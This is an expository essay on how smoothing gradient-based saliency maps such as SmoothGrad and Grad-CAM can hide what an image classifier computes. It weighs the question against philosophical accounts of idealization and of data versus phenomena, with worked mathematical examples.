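# When Smoothing an Explanation Hides What a Model Computes

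## What smoothing does to an explanation

In research on neural networks, smoothing means simplifying an explanation of a network's output by averaging, blurring or filtering it, or by dropping its small components. Most of these explanations are pictures that show which parts of an input influenced the output, or where in the input the network's internal units responded. Before smoothing, they tend to be speckled and hard to read. Smoothing makes them easier to read by removing detail, but researchers disagree about whether that detail is noise or part of how the network works.

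### The classifier and its maps

ResNet-50 is an image classifier from 2015 that researchers still use as a standard test case. A photograph of a tabby cat enters the network as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. About fifty layers of arithmetic turn these into 1,000 scores, one for each label in ImageNet, the collection of photographs the network was trained on. We write $S_c(x)$ for the score of label $c$ on image $x$. The network's prediction is the label with the highest score, here "tabby cat".

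An attribution map scores each part of the input for its influence on the model's output. The simplest kind uses derivatives, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with a single pixel. Suppose that raising one of the pixel's colour values from 232 to 233 lowers the cat score from 96.5% to 96.4%. The change in the score divided by the change in the colour value approximates a derivative. Repeating this for every pixel would take an enormous number of runs, but one forward and one backward pass through the network give all the derivatives. The raw gradient, $\partial S_c/\partial x$, consists of these derivatives of the output with respect to each input value, without any averaging or filtering.

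Even this map depends on some choices about how to display it. People often ignore the signs of the values, add up the three colour channels and cap the brightest one per cent of pixels. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) reports that without the cap, a few extreme values can leave the rest of the picture almost entirely black.

An activation map shows how strongly the network's internal units respond at each position of the input. The last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels of units, and each channel is a 7 by 7 grid of responses. Grad-CAM, one of the most popular explanation methods, weights each channel by the average gradient of the chosen label's score, adds the weighted channels together, and enlarges the resulting 7 by 7 grid to the size of the photograph.

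The raw gradient gives the exact effect of tiny changes to single pixels. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that this doesn't make it a full account of what caused the prediction. The cat's ears, for example, may have pushed the score up to a plateau where further small changes to them do nothing, so their gradient is close to zero even though their effect on the score is large.

### Why the raw gradient looks speckled

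Networks like ResNet-50 use ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A network of these units computes a function made of linear pieces. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border between pieces. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image along a path so short that its two ends looked the same to a person. The network labelled every image on the path correctly, but the derivatives at a single pixel fluctuated sharply.

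Depth makes this worse. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) proved that in plain ReLU networks the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, so the gradient of a 24-layer network already resembles white noise. ResNets slow this decay to about one over the square root of the depth by combining skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, with a rescaling step called batch normalization. The proof covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. We can therefore infer little from it about how much of the speckle in a trained ResNet-50 comes from this effect.

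*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly, in trained networks, whether the speckle is noise or a structural property of the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same architecture with ordinary ReLUs and with versions whose sharp corner they had rounded off. They then computed the average spatial frequency of the raw gradient, which is high when a map changes from one pixel to the next and low when it consists of broad regions. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it was 0.390 on their scale with ordinary ReLUs and 0.202 with the rounded versions, without any smoothing of the map itself. Much of the speckle therefore comes from the function the network computes. Mehrpanah and colleagues also read it as a sign that the network relies on fine detail for its predictions. The experiment is weaker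 evidence for that, because a function can have sharp corners that seldom affect which label it predicts.

### Three operations that pass for denoising

The documentation for *grad-cam*, a PyPI library for drawing such maps, has a section called "Smoothing to get nice looking CAMs". It describes two options meant to reduce noise and make the map fit the objects better. One averages over altered copies of the image, and the other keeps only the strongest pattern in the activations. Blurring across pixels is a third common practice, and the three methods remove quite different things.

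One way to smooth an explanation is to average over several altered versions of the photograph. The library flips the image and changes its brightness slightly, while SmoothGrad adds random noise to each copy and averages the gradients. Averaging removes whatever varies from copy to copy. Because the average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average score, the SmoothGrad map is a correct gradient of the score averaged over all the noisy copies, rather than of the original score. The simpler function that a smoothed explanation describes is called a surrogate.

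Blurring replaces each value in the map with a weighted mean of its neighbours, which removes high spatial frequencies, meaning detail that changes from one pixel to the next, even when that detail is stable. A coarse grid has much the same effect. When Grad-CAM enlarges a 7-by-7 grid to the full photograph, each cell covers 1,024 pixels. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that 14-by-14 maps for a hand-sign classifier highlighted the right region but could not resolve the boundaries of individual fingers.

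Methods that drop small components choose what to remove by size alone. The library's second switch keeps only the first principal component, the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in the weighted activations. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, set a threshold instead. As they trace the gradient back from the output, they let it through a unit only if the unit's activation times its gradient is large enough compared with the others in its layer. For a photograph of a butterfly, a threshold between the 80th and 90th percentile kept the butterfly and some flowers and grass. Above the 95th, little remained except the spots on the wing. Kim and colleagues say the flowers and grass may have helped the network identify the butterfly, so the choice of threshold determined whether the map showed evidence the network may have used.

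Suppose the cat's fur gives the gradient a pattern of +1 and −1 on alternate pixels, the same in every altered copy. Averaging over copies preserves this pattern, but a blur reduces it to zero. A broad blob that switches sign from copy to copy would survive the blur but vanish in the average. A size threshold keeps whichever values are large, regardless of how finely they vary across pixels or whether they change between copies.

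Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured how far several methods move away from the raw gradient. They define an "explanation gap" as the squared difference between the gradients of the model and the surrogate, summed over the data. Because the surrogate is usually implicit, they use the change in average spatial frequency as a proxy. The raw gradient of ResNet-50 scored 0.263. SmoothGrad shifted that by 0.017, and Grad-CAM by 0.130, about half of the original value. In a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, the shifts were 0.001 and 0.041 from a starting value of 0.222. These figures measure how much detail a method changes, but not the role of that detail. The proxy also doesn't measure position, so a map slid sideways across the photograph would have a gap of zero.

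### What the removed part may be

If $E$ is the original map and $\tilde{E}$ is the smoothed one, smoothing removes $R = E - \tilde{E}$. The question is what $R$ consists of.

Imagine photographing a banknote in poor light and running a denoising filter over the picture. The filter takes out the grain from the camera's sensor, which was never on the note. It takes out faint creases, which are on the note but have no bearing on whether it is genuine. It may also take out the microprinting that a bank clerk would check with a magnifying glass. The removed part of an explanation can have any of these three statuses:

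- An error of the explanation method. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image before drawing it. As Smilkov and colleagues point out, a black-and-white edge in the photograph can then appear as an edge in the map even where the gradient has none.
- A true but unimportant detail of the model. Kim and colleagues replaced the corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10-by-10 square of random pixels. The square carried no information about the label and test accuracy hardly changed, yet the raw gradient was nonzero inside it.
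- A mechanism that the model relies on. If the network tells a tabby from other animals partly by the fine grain of its fur, a blur removes the evidence of that.

A nonzero derivative in the corner means that the score changes when those pixels change, so the map is right about the network, which responds to something useless. Kim and colleagues instead describe their result as proof that such maps can be untruthful. They add that not all of the speckle is necessarily irrelevant in this way.

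The same reasoning applies more widely. Suppose that $E$ is the raw gradient and that a filter splits it cleanly into a slow-changing part and a fast-changing part $R$. The two parts are then perpendicular, and a small step from $x$ to $x + tR$ changes the score by about $t\lVert R\rVert^2$. The model therefore responds to any nonzero $R$, at least for tiny changes. So with a raw gradient, "error" can only mean an error of interpretation, namely mistaking the slope at one point for a pixel's importance. It remains open whether the response persists for changes of a realistic size and whether it helps determine the label. For some purposes, an explanation may fairly leave out even a real mechanism, which is a matter for the philosophy of science.

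We can't tell by looking at $R$ whether it reflects what the model computes. Smilkov and colleagues said in 2017 that we can't know in advance whether the noise reflects a truth about how networks classify, and work on adversarial examples in 2019 led to the claim that smoothing hides features with real predictive value. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) draw maps on training images to show which regions shaped a later prediction. They write in an appendix that it "remains uncertain" whether the noise in these maps encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method. They smooth it away anyway, typically by averaging over 50 copies of the image with noise at 10% of the pixel range. They then describe the sharp fluctuations as often mere artifacts of the model's piecewise-linear nature. "Artifact" is an odd word here, because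 the map is supposed to explain that piecewise-linear model.

Bacha and George tested their smoothed maps. They kept the top-ranked 20% of a training image's pixels, replaced the others with the dataset's mean, trained the network for one more step and measured its loss, or error, on a test image. Over 1,000 pairs of images, the loss was on average 0.161 lower than when they kept a random 20% of pixels instead. The part that survives smoothing therefore contains influential pixels. But they compared the smoothed maps only with random pixels, not with the raw maps, so the test gives no evidence about what smoothing removed.

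### Clear to people, faithful to the model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) gives a more exact standard for maps, under which a faithful map identifies all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. Smoothing can violate this standard by deleting a pattern that the network uses, and a blur can also violate it by spreading colour onto pixels with no influence.

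Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged their maps by eye, partly by whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. This criterion assumes that the classifier relies on the object. If the classifier did use the background, a map that correctly showed this would look worse.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) shows how far trust can follow appearance. In the study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated raw-gradient maps from different networks. One network had ordinary training. Another was trained on images altered to cause mistakes, and also blurred its internal activation maps. Agreement with the statement "I trust the model's classification" rose from 2.02 out of 5 for the ordinary network to 3.14 for the blurred one. But on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures that supplied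 half of the test images, the blurred network was less accurate on unaltered images, at 80.3% against 89.9% for the ordinary network. The maps' faithfulness score barely changed, from 0.22 to 0.23. Because the blur is inside the network, the two sets of maps describe different models, so the study does not show that smoothing a finished map misleads anyone.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by deletion. They remove the highest-ranked parts of the image first and record how fast the model's confidence falls. Poolpol and colleagues did this for seven methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans. In a malignant example, every method that explained a specific diagnosis marked the lesion, but their deletion scores differed widely. Grad-CAM, whose map was the most diffuse, tied for the best score at 0.336, where lower is better and a random ranking scored 0.512. Most of the others scored above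 0.41. The scores also depend on how patches are removed. When Poolpol and colleagues painted the patches black instead of masking them inside the network, all the methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, and the random ranking scored 0.355.

So Grad-CAM did well on deletion in one study and had the largest explanation gap in another. These findings are compatible because this deletion test removes whole patches, and a map that has lost its pixel-level detail can still rank the patches correctly. On the tabby photograph, such a map could correctly mark the cat's flank without showing whether the network used the outline or the fur.

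## When a simplification is legitimate

Nearly every scientific explanation leaves something out, as does a map that can't separate outline from fur. Philosophers use the term "idealization" for a deliberate distortion in a scientific model or explanation that serves understanding or some other purpose. Their debate about which idealizations are acceptable offers criteria for judging a smoothed map.

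### Gas molecules and road pollution

*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) contrasts two distortions. The first is in the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, which relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas. Physicists derive the law by assuming that gas particles do not interact. Real particles do interact, yet the law has been in use since 1834. The second is in a model of nitrogen pollution that RIVM, the Dutch health institute, built in 2021. To save computation, the modellers let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. RIVM later removed the 5 km limit because it shifted too much of the blame from highways to farms.

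Both models contain a falsehood, so falsehood alone can't explain why scientists kept one and corrected the other. What matters is whether the falsehood affects the answer people want from the model. In the gas, it has almost no effect. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, give the derivation. It starts from the partition function, a sum over all the states of the gas according to their energy $E$, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant:

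$$Z = \sum e^{-E/kT}$$

If the $N$ particles don't interact, the space available to each one is proportional to the volume, so $Z = V^N f(T)^N$ for some function $f$ of the temperature. The pressure then follows by differentiation:

$$PV = VkT\,\frac{d \ln Z}{dV} = NkT$$

Without the false assumption, the same physics gives a longer equation:

$$\frac{PV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \frac{D}{V^3} + \dots$$

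The term with $B$ corrects for interactions between pairs of particles, the term with $C$ for triplets, and so on. Doubling the volume at the same temperature halves the pair term and quarters the triplet term. In a thin, hot gas all these terms become negligible, leaving the ideal gas law. At high pressure they are too large to ignore, and physicists use other equations.

The 5 km cut-off can't be defended in that way. At a farm 10 km from a highway, the model set the highway's contribution to zero whatever the true figure was, and the dispute was about how much roads and farms each contributed. The same cut-off might have done little harm if the question had been about pollution right beside a highway.

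Sullivan takes her criterion from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds what she calls the minimalist view. On this view, an explanation should isolate the difference-makers, the factors whose removal would change the outcome, and may distort only the rest. According to a review of his book *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens finds the difference-makers by starting with a model, a set of true statements from which the outcome follows by a derivation that mirrors part of the process that caused it. He then makes the statements more abstract until they strike the best balance of generality, accuracy and cohesion. Everything left in the model is a difference-maker.

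Whether a detail is a difference-maker depends on how precisely we describe the outcome. Strevens's example, which the blog post *Idealisations in Economics* retells, is Boyle's law. It says that at constant temperature, the pressure of a gas times its volume is roughly constant. The standard explanation assumes that molecules never collide. Collisions do affect the exact value of the product, but they're irrelevant to why it stays roughly constant. Similarly, suppose that erasing the fur's grain lowers a classifier's cat score from 96.5% to 94%. The grain is then a difference-maker for the score but not for the label "tabby cat", so a map without it could be a fair explanation of the label but a bad one of the score.

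### Explanations as models of a model

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin gave computer scientists a reason to look to philosophy for help. She urged them to replace opaque models with ones that people can follow when making high-stakes decisions. The usual alternative is to explain the opaque model with a simpler one, but Rudin wrote that such explanations "must be wrong", a phrase Sullivan quotes.

Her objection applies to LIME, a method from 2016 that explains one prediction at a time. To explain why a network labelled a photograph "cat", LIME makes many copies of it with different regions greyed out and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear equation to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The user sees only the regions that matter most in that equation, with the rest of the photograph greyed out.

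Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, restates the case against such methods in three premises: the explanation computes a different function from the network, it sometimes predicts a different label, and an explanation with both defects probably doesn't provide much understanding. Fleisher accepts the first two premises but denies the third, because the ideal gas law has both defects too. It represents a causal structure that gases don't have, and its predictions go wrong outside certain conditions. If students still learn something about gases from it, users can learn something about a network from LIME, which Fleisher regards as an idealized model of another model.

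Fleisher looks for three benefits that distinguish an idealization from a plain mistake. An idealization makes the model simple enough to follow. It shows that a factor is irrelevant by giving it an obviously false value, as when the ideal gas law sets the interactions between molecules to zero. It can also leave out some real causes so that people can study the others. Fleisher treats these benefits as signs of an idealization rather than proof, since anybody can write down a simple model that is false.

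The last benefit goes beyond the minimalist view, because it lets an explanation leave out real difference-makers. Fleisher takes it from the philosopher Angela Potochnik, whose example is a model of vampire bats that share blood with hungry neighbours. The model represents every interaction as one between two bats, in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. None of this is close to true, but the model isolates how returning favours benefits the bats over time.

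This defence only partly carries over to smoothing. SmoothGrad replaces the network with a surrogate, so it fits the description of a model of a model, and it also simplifies, but it doesn't show what it leaves out. A LIME user can see the grey regions and knows that the method has set them aside. A blurred map has no marks where fine detail used to be, so someone who has never seen the raw gradient may take the map for the complete explanation.

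Rudin also makes an argument that Fleisher's reply doesn't refute. He reports her view that for many tasks a readable model, such as a short decision tree, is about as accurate as a neural network. Where that's true, nobody needs an idealized explanation. Fleisher agrees that this is a strong reason to prefer the readable model, but he notes that many developers think neural networks have a real advantage in tasks like visual recognition.

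### Sullivan's five questions

Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows what methods like LIME aim for but doesn't ask whether they achieve it. Her framework separates five things that have to fit together.

What an explanation may leave out depends on its purpose. Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan. The applicant may want to know why, or what to change before applying again. If gender made the biggest difference to the decision, an explanation of why has to include it, but advice on what to change can't, because the applicant can't act on it. Sullivan accepts this omission as long as the bank makes clear that it is giving advice, not the reason for its decision. So an explanation may fairly omit even a mechanism that decided the outcome. By the same reasoning, a coarse map may be enough for a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan to look at again, but not for a developer who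 wants to know what the network found there.

The idealization practice comes next. It consists of the operations that produce the distortion and the reason they suit the purpose. For a smoothed map, the operation might be averaging over copies, and the reason might be that whatever varies between copies can't matter to the label. The practice is based on ideals, which in the minimalist case are simplicity and the isolation of difference-makers. Rules make the ideals testable. The last part is the presentation to users. Physicists know where the ideal gas law departs from the truth, but most people who see an explanation of a neural network don't know what its designers simplified, so an explanation can pass every technical test and still fail by misleading them.

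Sullivan offers three candidate rules for the minimalist view. Here $b$ is the opaque model, $e$ is the explanation, $X$ is the set of the input's features, and $I_e$ is the set of features the explanation treats as irrelevant.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Map | $\forall x\; b(x) = e(x)$ | The explanation gives the same output as the model for every input. |
| Elimination | $\forall Y \subset I_e\; b(X - Y) = b(X)$ | Removing any selection of the supposedly irrelevant features leaves the model's decision unchanged. |
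| Probability | $\forall x\; P(\text{rule}(x)) > t$ | Another rule, such as map, holds with a probability above a chosen threshold $t$. |

LIME fails the map rule, and so does SHAP, a method that uses game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Sullivan cites a 2019 test in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the model it explained, and LIME often did worse. But we learn little from these failures because the map rule is so strict. As Fleisher points out, a simple model that matched the network everywhere would be just as accurate, so the network would be unnecessary. We would not learn much from a pass either, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. The probability rule is more lenient, though Sullivan doubts that even 80% agreement is enough for a causal explanation.

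The elimination rule comes closest to Strevens's own test, but her evidence on it is indirect. In 2024 she knew of no experiment that checked it. Researchers had built classifiers that hid their most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, and she infers from this that the two methods don't reliably satisfy the rule. Because those classifiers were rigged, the work proves that failures can happen but not how common they are in ordinary networks. Her finding of "widespread idealization failure" therefore has stronger support for the map rule than for the elimination rule, which is the better of the two.

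### The elimination rule on a toy classifier

A small example makes the elimination rule easier to assess. Suppose a classifier looks for three features in a photograph: a cat's outline, fur with a fine grain, and a collar, which it has learned to associate with dogs. Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the score is

$$S = 3 \cdot \text{outline} + 2 \cdot \text{fur} - 2 \cdot \text{collar}$$

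The label is "cat" if $S$ is greater than 2 and "dog" otherwise. Our photograph contains all three features. A smoothed map highlights only the outline, so the supposedly irrelevant set $I_e$ consists of the fur and the collar.

| Removed | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | cat |
| Collar | 5 | cat |
| Fur | 1 | dog |
| Fur and collar | 3 | cat |

Removing everything the map left out does not change the model's answer, because the effects of the fur and the collar cancel out, but removing only the fur changes the answer from cat to dog. The map fails the rule only because the rule covers every selection of the irrelevant features. Bacha and George's test replaced all the low-ranked pixels together, so it could not have detected such a cancellation.

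In a photograph of the same cat without its collar, the score is 5 with the fur and 3 without it, and the label is "cat" both times. The same map now passes, although the classifier gives the fur the same weight as before. This is why Sullivan says that researchers would have to test elimination separately for each decision. Passing also doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, since the fur contributed to the score even though the outline alone was enough for the label.

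Redundancy causes a further problem. If the score were $3 \cdot \text{outline} + 3 \cdot \text{fur}$, with the same cut-off, either feature alone would be enough. A map showing only the outline or only the fur would therefore pass, though they would explain the label differently. A map that highlights every feature also passes, because it leaves nothing out. The raw gradient nearly does this, since hardly any of its values are exactly zero. Elimination therefore has to be combined with the minimalist ideal of simplicity, and even together they may not single out one explanation.

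The rule is also hard to apply in practice. If a map on a 7 by 7 grid marks nine cells as important, the other forty can be removed in $2^{40}$ combinations, over a trillion. Researchers can only sample these, so they would be testing the probability version of the rule. And smoothing rarely produces a neat list of irrelevant features. A blur removes fine variation everywhere in the map, including from the parts it highlights. To apply the rule, we have to find the pattern in the photograph or the network's activations that matches the lost variation, remove it, and see whether the decision holds. Pixel-deletion scores use a related test, but they usually start by removing the parts that a map ranks highest.

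When a method fails, Sullivan suggests trying a different practice before giving up on the method. Chemists use two theories of bonding with incompatible assumptions because each captures something the other misses. Explanation methods could be used together in the same way. She cites a study in which attacks designed to fool LIME did not work on SHAP, although attacks designed for SHAP did affect LIME. A smoothed map could be shown with a picture of what the smoothing removed. Sullivan warns that several explanations at once can overwhelm users, and nobody has yet worked out how to weigh them when they conflict.

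### Convenience or understanding

Everyone discussed so far except Rudin has assumed that a well-chosen falsehood can help people understand something. Sullivan and Khalifa questioned this in 2019. They agree that the ideal gas law is useful and that it correctly marks the interactions between molecules as irrelevant. But the longer equation leads to the same conclusion without any false assumption. They argue that the false assumption adds only convenience, by making the calculations easier and the irrelevance easier to spot, and that the law's value for understanding comes from the parts that are approximately true.

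Sullivan and Khalifa argue that a simplification isn't a source of scientific insight just because people would never have noticed an irrelevance without it. They give the joking example of people who can grasp that Einstein's IQ has no bearing on gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community of sentient beings that has banished Einstein. The pretence would help them, but we wouldn't call it a source of scientific insight. Sullivan and Khalifa suspect that philosophers have confused understanding a model with understanding the thing it describes, since even a crackpot theory can be easy to follow. They don't claim that a falsehood could never contribute to understanding, only that existing examples fit their view and that defenders of idealization need to offer a better one.

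Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is closer to the situation with neural networks, because it is meant to identify a cause. Schelling placed two types of agent on a grid and let each one move if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own type. The grid became segregated. The model leaves out the money people pay to move and the laws that have kept groups apart in real cities. Sullivan and Khalifa point out that the model alone shows only a possible cause. It took surveys of residents' preferences to show that such preferences operate in real cities. A surrogate can likewise suggest that a network relies on outlines, but only a test on the network can confirm it.

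This dispute matters less in practice than it might seem. Strevens and his critics agree that ignoring the interactions is safe only when they don't affect the result. For a smoothed map, the equivalent of using the longer equation is to put the removed part back and check that the conclusion stays the same. Sullivan and Khalifa warn that the smoothed map's clarity is not evidence in its favour.

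*Models Don't Decompose That Way* raises a deeper objection, arguing that many of the best scientific models can't be divided cleanly into accurate parts that matter and distorted parts that don't. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* argues that such models can still explain, because systems with very different physical details often show the same large-scale behaviour. The objection has some force for neural networks. If a classifier computed its score by multiplying an outline feature by a fur feature, removing either would bring the score to zero, and there would be no answer to how much each one contributed.

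### Who decides what is noise

Smoothing also assumes that a map has a signal and some noise to separate. Bogen and Woodward (1988), in *Saving the Phenomena*, defended a similar assumption about science in general, using the melting point of lead. Repeated thermometer readings of the same sample differ slightly, even with good equipment. These readings, the data, depend on the purity of the lead, the workings of the thermometer and the attention of the observer, and no theory could explain each of them. A theory instead explains the phenomenon that lead melts at about 327 °C, a temperature scientists estimate from the mean of the readings. Bogen and Woodward regard phenomena as part of the natural order, which scientists discover rather than invent. For Woodward (1989), the main worry is therefore whether a supposed phenomenon is a real effect or an artifact of the instruments. Cameron Buckner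 has since raised the same worry about adversarial examples.

McAllister (1997), in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, objected that the data don't tell us where to draw the line. Any set of data is the sum of a simple pattern and a remainder, for example

$$F(x) = (a \sin \omega x + b \cos \omega x) + R(x)$$

and we can do this with infinitely many patterns. The lead readings are a flat line plus some noise, but they are also a gentle wave plus slightly different noise, as if the melting point depended on something nobody has identified yet. Requiring the pattern to be simple or stable doesn't help, because infinitely many patterns meet any such requirement if we tolerate enough noise. Somebody has to decide how much noise to tolerate, and McAllister concludes that investigators stipulate which patterns count as phenomena. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses. Newton accepted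 less noise and described curves that depart from ellipses because the planets pull on one another.

Others have disputed this conclusion. Apel (2011) denies that phenomena are patterns in data, and Woodward (2011), in *Data and phenomena*, restates and defends the original distinction. McAllister has since gone further, arguing in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026) that every pattern in a data set is evidence of something in the world, and that noise in one context must be signal in another. For example, variations in gravity make the sea about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka. Factors such as tides, currents and differences in water density make the Pacific end of the Panama Canal about 0.2 metres higher than the Atlantic end. A scientist mapping gravity could smooth away the smaller difference, but a scientist studying currents would need to keep it. Similarly, astronomers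 who recorded the spectra of stars treated the marks left by ozone in the earth's atmosphere as noise, until another researcher used them to reconstruct twentieth-century ozone levels.

A smoothed map divides $E$ into $\tilde{E}$ and $R$ in this way, and a different blur would divide it differently. With a network we can do more than look at the data, so a causal test might settle which part is noise. McAllister considered a causal criterion in 1997 but rejected it. He argued that phenomena presumably cause every pattern to some extent, and that we couldn't tell which patterns they cause unless we already knew which phenomena exist.

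The worry about prior knowledge is much weaker for a network. A researcher can erase the grain of the fur from the photograph, leave everything else alone and run the network again, without knowing in advance what mechanisms it contains. The network can process the same photograph any number of times without the scatter found in thermometer readings. Fleisher's account of explanation relies on this notion of cause, in which one thing causes another if changing it alone changes the other across a variety of circumstances.

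A two-pixel example shows that McAllister's other reason still applies. A network whose score is the value of the left-hand pixel has gradient $(1, 0)$. Blurring the gradient gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and removes $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$. Adding a small multiple $t$ of either part to the image raises the score by $t/2$, so the test gives no reason to call one part signal and the other noise. Yet changing the right-hand pixel alone doesn't change the score, so the weight that the blurred map puts on that pixel is wrong.

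An intervention gives a definite answer about each pattern we try, but we have to choose which patterns to try, whether to explain the label or the score, how large a change to make, and what to put in place of whatever we remove. The replacement matters because a photograph with the fur erased may look unlike any of the images the network was trained on, and the label may change for that reason alone. These choices are stipulations, as McAllister would expect, but they settle only which question we are asking, not its answer. For the cat without a collar, the fur makes no difference to the label but does affect the score, whichever result a researcher would prefer.

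## Averaging gradients over noisy inputs

SmoothGrad, the averaging method from 2017, requires the user to choose a noise level. This amounts to choosing how large a change to make to the input, as anyone testing what a network responds to must do. Users seldom choose the level with a particular question in mind.

### The procedure

To explain the label "tabby cat" for the photograph, SmoothGrad goes through four steps:

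1. Fix a noise level $s$ and a number of copies $n$.
2. Make $n$ copies of the photograph. To every colour value in every copy, add a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$.
3. Compute the raw gradient of the cat score at each copy.
4. Average the $n$ gradients, value by value.

If $f$ is the cat score as a function of the image, the result is

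$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + z_i), \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, s^2 I)$$

Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies. They chose the noise level by eye, judging that it balanced a sharp map against keeping the structure of the photograph. They add that the ideal level varies from image to image.

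Smilkov and colleagues average the gradients because the derivatives may fluctuate sharply at small scales, so that the speckle comes from "essentially meaningless local variations". If so, the gradient at one point is less informative than an average over its neighbourhood. They present this as a conjecture and mention another possible cause, that random noise may affect some textures more than others. In that case, the map might look cleaner partly because the noise has obscured the cat's fur, which the network may depend on.

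### The gradient of a blurred model

Suppose we ran the network on infinitely many noisy copies and averaged the scores. This defines a new function, the blurred model:

$$f_s(x) = \mathbb{E}_z[f(x+z)]$$

Shifting $x$ slightly shifts every noisy copy by the same amount, so the derivative of the average score is the average of the derivatives:

$$\nabla f_s(x) = \mathbb{E}_z[\nabla f(x+z)]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side, so apart from sampling error it gives the exact gradient of $f_s$. The equation also holds for ReLU networks, whose gradient is undefined at the corners, because a random copy has zero probability of landing exactly on a corner. *AdaptGrad* (2024) describes SmoothGrad in signal-processing terms, as an estimate, from random samples, of the gradient convolved with a bell curve. The equation shows that with enough copies SmoothGrad does smooth the gradient of the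 prediction function, contrary to a conclusion by Seo and colleagues that is repeated in a review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

To see what the blur removes, think of $f$ as a sum of waves and take one of them, $\sin(w \cdot x)$. Averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\sin(w \cdot (x+z))] = \sin(w \cdot x)\,\mathbb{E}[\cos(w \cdot z)] + \cos(w \cdot x)\,\mathbb{E}[\sin(w \cdot z)]$$

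The last term averages to zero because positive and negative noise are equally likely. The expected cosine is $e^{-s^2\lVert w\rVert^2/2}$. Averaging therefore multiplies the wave by this factor without shifting it. The factor is close to one for slow waves and falls very quickly as the frequency increases.

The frequency $w$ measures how fast the score rises and falls as the pixel values change, whereas spatial frequency measures how fast a map changes from one pixel to the next. That is why averaging preserves the alternating pattern of +1 and −1 described earlier, however speckled it looks. A linear model with those weights has the same gradient at every noisy copy. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) make the same distinction but find that the two kinds of frequency tend to occur together in practice.

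With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and $s = 0.1$, SmoothGrad removes responses that oscillate over changes too small to see, but it keeps a steady slope, even along a direction that an adversary could use to change the label. A noisy copy of ResNet-50's input lies at a distance of about 39 from the original, because small shifts in 150,528 values add up, but along any single direction the copy has typically moved by only 0.1. Averaging keeps 45% of the height of a wave that repeats every 0.5 along its direction, and 4% if it repeats every 0.25. A change of 0.25 spread evenly over the whole photograph alters each value by about a sixth of one grey level.

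Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that SmoothGrad has a second description, which needs no derivatives. With infinitely many copies, the value it gives to pixel $i$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i, f(a))}{s^2}$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy of the image. This is the slope of the best straight-line fit to the scores of the noisy copies. It is also what a version of LIME produces when it perturbs the image with the same noise instead of greying out regions. A best fit can still be a poor fit, and SmoothGrad doesn't report how good it is.

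### A line with a ripple

A function of one variable is enough to show what can go wrong:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$$

This function is a straight line with a small, fast ripple. Its slope is $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, so the raw gradient at $x = 0$ is 6. Smoothing with $s = 0.1$ multiplies the ripple by $e^{-12.5}$, or about four millionths, so the smoothed gradient is almost exactly 1.

The function and its blurred copy never differ by more than about 0.1, but their slopes at zero differ by 5. So a surrogate can give images nearly the same scores as the model and still have a very different map. This matters because theorists often rely on the scores being close. For instance, *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) extends its results from smooth networks to ReLU networks by applying them to a blurred copy, which approaches the original as the noise shrinks.

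Which slope is right depends on the change we want to explain:

| Change in $x$ | Actual change in $f$ | Raw gradient predicts | SmoothGrad predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| −0.031 to 0.031 | 0.263 | 0.377 | 0.063 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.974 | 6 | 1 |

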